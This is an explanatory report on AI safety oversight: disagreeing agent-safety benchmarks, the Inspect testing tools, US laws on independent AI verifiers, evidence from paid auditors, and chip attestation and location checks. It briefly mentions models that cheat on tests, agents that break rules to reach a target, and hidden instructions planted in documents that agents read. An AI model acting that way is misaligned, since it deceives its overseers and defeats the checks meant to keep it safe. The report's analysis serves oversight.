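The disagreement is especially clear for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models on each of four benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's W, is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they do not agree at all. The result was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed less than they normally would by chance. With only twelve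 models, the study could have missed a weak agreement, but it is unlikely to have missed a strong one. If Fenwright sold an agent, the agent could look safe or unsafe depending on which of the four benchmarks the bank knew about.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and Shang, 2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. A fourth test agreed much more closely with one of the three, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, which suggests that tests can agree when they measure the same thing. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks was strong among the first seven models but vanished across all 18, so even a careful comparison of a few models can mislead.

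A buyer who compares only headline scores on the R-Judge test could prefer a useless program to a model with some ability to recognise unsafe behaviour. In the test, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe finds all the unsafe ones. If about 53 per cent of the records are unsafe, 53 per cent of its labels are correct, and its F1 is 2 × 0.53 ÷ 1.53, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

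Small models, which a firm like Fenwright might well use, have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested 26 of them on five safety suites and found that a model could rank near the top of one suite and far down another. The rankings were least reliable when many answers were ambiguous, because different reasonable ways of counting those answers changed the order.

Different rankings don't prove that any of the tests is bad. Li and colleagues' four benchmarks covered misuse, hidden instructions planted in documents, and models that break rules to reach a target, and a model may handle one of these well and another badly. This is also a reason not to rely on a single overall grade, and the bank would learn more from AILuminate's grades for each hazard. For agents, MLCommons (2026) has drafted a set of maturity levels, starting with "research grade", in which higher levels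 are meant to correspond to more reliable information about a system. A study like Li and colleagues' could not include AILuminate's published grades next to another suite's results without breaking MLCommons' rule on comparisons.

### An open alternative

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. A researcher supplies the questions and a scoring method, and Inspect puts the questions to any model and records the results. It does not set a pass mark. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), the software developer JJ Allaire built Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the developer of Grok have since adopted it.

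UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that other governments also use Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own, has built its testing platform on Inspect. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists Inspect under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the software. If the institute lost its funding or changed its policy, users could keep using their own copies. More than 240 people have contributed to the code.

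Users of open software still depend on whoever maintains it. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains implementations of more than 200 published tests. Arcadia Impact, a small British organisation, has managed it under contract to the institute since January 2025. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that volunteers do much of the work in five-week groups, with one manager for every five to ten engineers, and that each test is reviewed before it joins the collection.

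Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for $50,000, explains that the team ran short of money in autumn 2025, having asked for enough to pay three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. That covered about two-thirds of the engineering hours needed just to answer bug reports and review contributions on time. Private donors covered the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that a large funder should pay hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Governments and companies with far larger budgets were relying on work that cost about £30,000 a month when fully staffed.

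Users had also told the team that they did not fully trust some of the tests and spent time rechecking them. Some tests crashed, and others failed without warning, for instance when a model found a way to cheat. The US government's AI testing centre based its version of one cybersecurity test on the copy in this collection, so an error there could have affected official results in two countries. But because the code is public, an outsider who suspects an error can look for it and publish a correction without asking permission. Most of the questions are also public, so a developer could train on them. A tester that needs secret questions can run its own set through Inspect while the software stays public.

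## Licensed auditors and who pays them

Software such as Inspect can run a safety test, but someone still has to choose the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Several American laws and bills of 2026 give that job to independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against safety goals. Under nearly all of these measures, the company under review chooses and pays its verifier.

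### How the model should work

The model's main promoter is Fathom, an American non-profit. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed expert organisations compete to verify them, and AI companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

Fenwright, the invented chatbot company, might operate in a state that has set the goal that a chatbot must not give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. A verifier would turn that goal into a test. It might ask two groups of biology students to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure, one group with the chatbot and one without, and fail the chatbot if the group using it did much better. Fenwright would hire the verifier, fix any problems it found and receive a seal to show to the bank that buys its product. If Fenwright were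 later sued, the verification would count in its favour.

Under the European system, a standard has to wait until one committee agrees on its text, whereas each IVO can write its own criteria and revise them as models change. A developer that finds one IVO's method clumsy can go to another, but it can also look for the IVO least likely to fail it.

Fathom says it "developed and championed" the idea, so its account of the model should be read as an advocate's. It has no obvious commercial interest, since philanthropists fund it and it takes no donations from companies. But its claim that the leading laboratories are converging on IVOs is generous. Fathom itself reports that OpenAI's proposal would let developers retain their own auditors without a government licence and would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better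 than compulsory ones, but it wants checks to be compulsory where the risk is catastrophic.

### What the states did

Virginia acted first, in April 2026, but only ordered a study of the model. Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. According to Fathom, Connecticut sets the safety outcomes, independent experts verify whether products meet them, and participating companies gain a selling point.

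Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. Its SB 315 requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer must also hire an outside auditor every year, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and list its conflicts of interest in the report. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the audits begin in 2028 and that Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the law.

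An audit of this kind mainly checks whether a developer did what it promised. If Fenwright promised little in its plan, it could pass easily. An IVO is supposed to judge whether the promises were good enough, which is harder and gives the IVO more power.

California's legislature passed SB 813, its IVO bill, on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as IVOs. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but an IVO may take payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

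The state's role in setting goals shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The July version provided for a seven-member commission that would publish safety standards for IVOs to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so verifiers may end up depending on whoever owns a popular test suite. The working groups that will help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, which already have seats on the standards committees.

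The legal benefit of an audit is also modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning of this unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt Fenwright if a plaintiff found that the auditor had warned the company about the fault that caused the harm.

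A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register that matters more for market access. From 2029, auditors must register before selling any audit that a company needs to comply with California law. They may not audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit within the past twelve months. California also passed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If those audits fall under AB 1405, as seems likely, the companies will have to buy them from registered firms.

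Newsom then signed an executive order on 18 September that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. In the same order, he asked experts to consider placing IVO staff permanently inside the leading laboratories.

New York's proposal is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 15 May, every large developer would hire a verifier each year, and payment could not depend on the findings. The verifier would publish the summary of its report itself, so the developer could not soften it. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, they could use only state-accredited verifiers, but the explicit ban on financial stakes would no longer apply. Protection against conflicts of interest would then depend on the accreditation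 rules, which need only ensure that a verifier can "address" them.

### The federal bill

The federal version at first gave oversight of IVOs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft under which CAISI would license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and discipline them. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI itself in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

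The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had to split an earlier draft, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The licensing power moved in the process, and the bill they introduced on 23 July would give it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. CAISI does not license anyone today.

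The bill has not become law either. On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would expand independent verification and leave stronger state laws in place, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses.

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh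 it. This standard is very open-ended, so the specific criteria would come from the plan each IVO submits for its licence.

Fathom says that an IVO should crash-test the model itself and that the federal draft requires this. The July bill is vaguer, giving IVOs access to systems, staff and unredacted records but leaving the methods to regulation and each verifier's plan.

Some parts of the bill would make it harder for a developer to pressure a verifier. The IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they find.

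Other parts of the bill are weaker. The ban on result-based pay appears in the section on compliance audits, and the conflict rules for IVOs are left to later regulation. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry, although its main customers would be perhaps ten of the industry's largest companies. An IVO with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

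### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, doesn't license evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own testing. The code rules out evaluators that depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management. It doesn't forbid developers from paying evaluators, but an evaluator with many clients would presumably qualify more easily than one that depends on a single contract.

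The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough. The second is when it searched early for an evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it may also benefit a developer whose search failed because it offered a poor fee or too little access.

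| Rule | Who approves the verifier | Is the check compulsory? | Who hires and pays | Main conflict terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Government Operations Agency | Not under these laws | Assessed company | No pay tied to results; 12-month gap for former client staff |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | No licence | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Auditor must list its conflicts |
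| New York S. 10373 (bill) | State office, from 2029 | Yes, yearly | Developer | No pay tied to results; no financial stakes before 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for the largest developers | Developer | Independence from the industry; details left to regulation |
| EU code (voluntary) | No licence | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer | No financial, operational or management dependence |

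### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A verifier that gives Fenwright a failing result may not get Fenwright's next contract, and other developers will hear about it. Even without a bribe, this gives the verifier a reason to choose an easier test, accept a vague answer or describe a serious fault as a minor one.

The best evidence on whether this happens comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Polluting plants had to commission regular environmental audits. Each plant chose an auditor the regulator had approved, agreed a price and paid it, much like the arrangement under the American IVO laws.

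The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. They also picked the auditors for these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers later visited some plants unannounced and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how close their readings came to these back-checks.

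Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down the number the customer needed. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people.

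The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly among the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

Gujarat's auditors already had official approval, so a licence alone did not keep them honest. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so its results do not show whether random assignment, central payment or the back-checks mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A second verifier could still rerun the first one's tests on the same version of a model and compare the records, which would expose invented results, though not poor judgment.

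A rough calculation shows how often a regulator would need to recheck verifiers' reports to deter lying. Suppose a verifier would lose a contract worth $2 million in profit by reporting honestly, and would lose its licence, worth $15 million in future profits, if caught lying. If the regulator rechecks one report in five, and a recheck exposes a false report half the time, lying costs the verifier an average of $1.5 million (0.2 × 0.5 × $15 million), so a verifier that cares only about money would lie. If the regulator rechecks two reports in five, the average cost rises to $3 million and reporting honestly is more profitable. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but it does not require random or regular ones.

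Studies of factory inspections for global brands reach similar conclusions, with weaker methods. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined almost 17,000 such inspections in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did, and fewer when the same inspector had visited before. Factories that pay for their own inspections may differ in other ways, so the link with payment is only a correlation. The finding about repeat visits is still a reason for caution about California's idea of placing verifiers permanently inside laboratories, where they would see more but also get to know the people they are judging.

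### Bond ratings after the issuers began to pay

A rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will not repay its bonds. American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between these changes in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, which removes most differences between the bonds.

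While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds for which S&P could expect larger fees and in lower-quality bonds, whose issuers gain most from a generous rating. A general change in S&P's outlook should not have produced a rise that followed the fees so closely.

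Higher ratings are not necessarily less informative. In a 2014 study of the same change, Samuel Bonsall argued that agencies may learn more from issuers that pay them, and found that the ratings became more informative about the companies' later performance. An AI verifier has a similar reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it needs access to unreleased models and internal records. Letting the developer hire the verifier is an advantage here, but a law can also compel access, as the FRONTIER Act would.

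Competition did not solve the problem among credit rating agencies, although the IVO model relies on it. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch gained market share, the two established agencies' ratings became more generous and less closely related to bond prices. All three agencies earned their money mainly from issuers, so they had reason to compete for issuers' approval. By contrast, Han Xia reported in 2014 that S&P's ratings became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started covering the same companies. A market in AI verifiers would probably benefit more from one additional body paid by buyers or insurers than from several paid by developers.

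### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had described in its application. PIP had chosen and paid its notified body under EU law, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants tested. Purchase records could have exposed the fraud by showing that PIP bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it made. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors found that PIP was using industrial silicone.

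The PIP case is weaker evidence than Gujarat that who pays an auditor affects the audit. PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which has always presented itself as a victim of the fraud. An assessor who announces every visit is likely to find the factory in order, with or without a conflict of interest. But a certifier that wants to keep its customers has little reason to do more than the rules require, and the rules required little. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that something might be wrong.

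PIP's certifier assessed its quality system and design documents, much as a compliance auditor in Illinois will assess a developer's safety plan. An auditor who reads the plan and internal records but never tests the model customers use could make the same mistake.

PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. French courts disagreed for years, until an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of an AI catastrophe in the United States could not sue a licensed IVO for negligence. IVOs would be immune from suit unless a victim had died or been seriously injured and the plaintiff could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill's section on IVOs sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, so the main threat to a careless IVO would be the loss of its licence.

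The immunity makes it easier for small organisations to act as verifiers. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no small organisation could survive a lawsuit of that size or easily insure against one. Without some protection, the only willing verifiers might be the largest accounting firms, which sell many other services to the same developers. A limit on damages would also protect small verifiers, but would still give them a reason to be careful.

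### Too few verifiers

The EU responded to the PIP scandal with stricter rules for certifiers, which it calls notified bodies. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires them to make unannounced inspections of manufacturers at least every five years, and it made all of them apply for approval again. Many did not apply or had to wait for approval, and certification became a bottleneck.

When it proposed a delay in January 2023, the European Commission reported that only 36 notified bodies had approval under the new regulation. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, while about 21,400 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. An assessment often took 13 to 18 months. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so the EU extended the old certificates to 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device.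 The stricter checks that PIP had prompted came into full use years late.

AI evaluation starts with far less capacity. When the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, they called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or enough resources for complex audits. The groups had a motive to say this, but the small team that maintains Inspect's test collection has struggled to pay its own staff. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has evaluated leading models without payment from the developers. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators, but METR still needs their permission to test a model before release.

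Strict independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one or would like to. New York's bill would let the state bar verifiers' employees from joining a developer for a time after they leave. That would protect verdicts from bias, but it would also make working for a verifier less attractive to young engineers than working for a developer.

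The FRONTIER Act's main duty, that the largest developers retain an IVO, would take effect one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. EU legislators rejected a similar arrangement for the AI Act's standards. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for all of the largest developers, and any that could not find a verifier in time would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would at least require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

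None of the American laws and bills in the table combines random assignment with central payment, as Gujarat did. Anthropic has come closest to part of this. Its June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee quotes, proposes funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they do not depend on any one developer. The cost would be small. If ten developers each paid $10 million a year into a fund, the charge would be at most about 0.3 per cent of what a company must spend on AI to fall under the IVO rule. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay a registration fee, so Congress could collect the money in the same way.

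Random assignment is harder with only two or three verifiers, some of which may have a conflict of interest or lack the right specialists. Even then, a developer that cannot choose its verifier cannot punish it for a bad report. But central payment gives the government more influence over the verdict. An administration could more easily help a favoured company, or hurt one it disliked, if it also chose the verifier and paid the fee. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the fee in law, drawing the verifier by lot and letting the IVO publish its own findings, as New York's bill would.

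## Certified chips and remote attestation

An independent verifier can test the chatbot that Fenwright, a fictional AI company, shows it, but can't easily tell whether Fenwright's customers are still using the same chatbot a month later. Remote attestation could help. A chip sends the verifier a signed message identifying its hardware and the software it is running. The verifier then doesn't have to take Fenwright's word for it or visit the data centre, though it does have to trust the company that made the chip.

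### How a chip reports what it is running

Suppose Fenwright rents Nvidia chips from Rimbaline, an invented cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. The bank that uses Fenwright's chatbot wants to check that it is getting the version MLCommons graded.

Nvidia fixes a private signing key in each chip at the factory. According to Nvidia, software, firmware and the host system never have access to this key. Nvidia also certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip, much as a certificate authority certifies that a public key belongs to a company that signs images.

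When Rimbaline's server starts, each program measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash, so even a small change to a program changes it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of start-up code that measures the bootloader, which then measures the core of the operating system.

The bank sends the server a random number, and the chip adds it to the measurements and signs the whole report. Rimbaline can't reuse an old report from when its software was in order, because that report won't contain the new number.

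A verifier then checks the report. It follows the certificates from the chip's key up to Nvidia's root certificate, on which all the others depend, and checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It also compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce. The bank receives the result and decides how to respond.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that an Nvidia chip can do all this only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. On an Intel server, the bank therefore needs signed reports from both Intel and Nvidia, and the Nvidia chip releases its encryption keys for the session only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Nvidia says the protected chip reaches up to 98 per cent of its normal performance when a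 model is answering questions.

An Nvidia chip's attestation report covers the chip's firmware and settings, not a chatbot running on it. To prove which model is running, software in the protected machine must also compute a hash of the model's weights and add it to the report. A bank can then compare this hash with the one MLCommons recorded during its test. A match shows that the model is the one MLCommons tested, not that it is safe. Someone still has to read the hashing program to check that it works as intended.

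### Which steps depend on the maker

The IETF document separates the work into roles. One party vouches for the chip, another supplies the reference values, and a third checks the report. Nvidia offers to fill all three roles. The document notes that one organisation can fill several and that a manufacturer typically fills the first two.

| Task | What Nvidia does | Could someone else do it? |
|---|---|---|
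| Give the chip its identity | Fixes the key and certifies it | No |
| Say which firmware and drivers are genuine | Publishes signed reference values | Not without Nvidia's help |
| Check the report | Runs a remote checking service | Yes, with a local program or another company's service |
| Withdraw trust | Runs the service that lists revoked certificates | No, though a user can refuse a chip that Nvidia still trusts |
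| Act on the result | Nothing | Yes, the customer or regulator decides |

Rimbaline can avoid Nvidia's checking service fairly easily. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a verifier that runs on the customer's own machine, and Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, present Intel's checking service as another option. But every verifier has to use Nvidia's certificates and reference values, so competition between verifiers doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia.

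Nvidia can also withdraw its approval. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports in real time whether a chip's identity certificate is valid. If Nvidia revokes a version of a driver or chip firmware, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells the user to switch to another version. This is good security practice, because old versions often contain known vulnerabilities. But if Rimbaline needed a passing report to keep an import licence, a decision at Nvidia could suddenly put it in breach. A failure of Nvidia's service could do the same, and the IETF lists an unreachable verifier among the ways attestation can fail.

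Phones already show how much the list of approved software matters. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether an Android phone runs software that Google has certified, and some banking apps don't work on phones that fail. GrapheneOS, a version of Android hardened against attack, fails the stricter checks because Google hasn't certified it. The phone's chip can still produce a valid signed report showing that the phone runs GrapheneOS. GrapheneOS's developers publish the values an app would need to recognise such a report, but most apps rely on Google's check instead.

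### Proposed uses in AI safety

Attestation could keep a developer from recording the secret prompts of a safety test. If MLCommons put its prompts and Fenwright put its model into a protected machine, neither could read the other's secrets, and a signed report would identify the model and the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in *Attestable Audits* and ran common benchmarks on one of Meta's Llama models. The signed report doesn't show that the questions were good, but it would stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and selling another.

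Governments might use signed reports to check compliance with an agreement that limits the training of very large models. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a hash of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of the training, and inspectors would sample chips and repeat short stretches of it to check the stored hashes against those records. A developer that had trained a forbidden model would have to explain hashes that matched nothing in its records. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, because the scheme would not cover a hidden data centre.

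Another proposal is to limit what an exported chip can do. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses chips that need a renewed digital licence to keep working at full capacity. A government could refuse to renew the licence if an exporter broke its conditions, but whoever held the key used to sign licences could also disable a hospital's servers by mistake.

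In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast a new gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ether, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction.

### Finding exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed answer.

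Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's signed answer 5 milliseconds after sending its message, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

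Someone trying to cheat the location check can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so they can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer. A computer in Malaysia can't reply for a chip in Shenzhen because it doesn't have the chip's key. The check is therefore only as reliable as the key's secrecy, which depends on the chip's maker.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that NVIDIA's location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also can't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company could rent time on Rimbaline's machines without moving them.

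The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would allow the United States to export more chips. Without them, it says, officials must either restrict sales so broadly that buyers turn to Chinese chips, or approve sales and accept smuggling. The argument is plausible for countries such as Malaysia if officials relax the licensing rules once the checks work, but so far they have tightened those rules.

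### The Chip Security Act

No AI safety rule in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a company to use certified hardware or remote attestation. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which is an export control rather than a rule about how AI systems behave.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. In the committee's announcement, Representative John Moolenaar said the bill would advance the president's AI plan "by implementing location verification". But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. It recognised existing security practices and let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

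By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the Act and two related chip bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to keep all three bills in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

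Eastland describes the Act as directing the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The effect on buyers depends largely on whether officials accept either mechanism in practice. If they accept records and visits by inspectors, Rimbaline can comply without help from Nvidia after the sale. If they accept only signed location reports, each chip maker becomes the gatekeeper for its customers' compliance.

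Some supporters of the Act have a commercial interest in it. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill, and GeoComply sells location checks. Like SawStop and Thorn, GeoComply may well believe in the safety case, but it would also gain customers if the bill passed.

### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia at first resisted chip tracking, and it belonged to an industry group that called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. In August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, Nvidia's chief security officer published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The officer argued that a secret way to disable chips would be a gift to hackers. This is a sound objection to remote shutdown but a weaker one to a check that only reports a chip's location.

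The same year, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that shows a data centre's operator which chips are overheating, idle or faulty. Nvidia described it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies like Rimbaline that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. It did not give a start date. Rimbaline would then have to install the software under its supplier's terms, without any statute requiring it.

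The software sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, including how heavily customers use their chips. Some customers may not want to share this because Nvidia runs its own cloud, DGX Cloud. Nvidia has published the code of the program that collects the data, so customers can at least see what it sends. The service is free and runs integrity checks daily or on demand.

The software supports signed reports only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, but without attestation. Hopper includes the H100, which vendors in a Shenzhen market were selling openly, according to Transformer. The H100 can produce signed reports, and researchers have used it to demonstrate location checks, so Nvidia could presumably add attestation for Hopper.

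Buyers may adopt the software even where nobody requires it. The Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a Malaysian hub, as saying that if promising to use the tool would help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". If licensing officers come to expect that promise, companies that use other chips will need to offer something similar.

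The licence requirement comes from a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers renting. A company needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned customer more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", the official measure of computing power. An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule relies on paperwork instead of hardware checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and must resolve any refusal to provide this information before going ahead. Attestation would add little here, because it doesn't show who owns the company renting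 the chips.

### The queue for validated encryption

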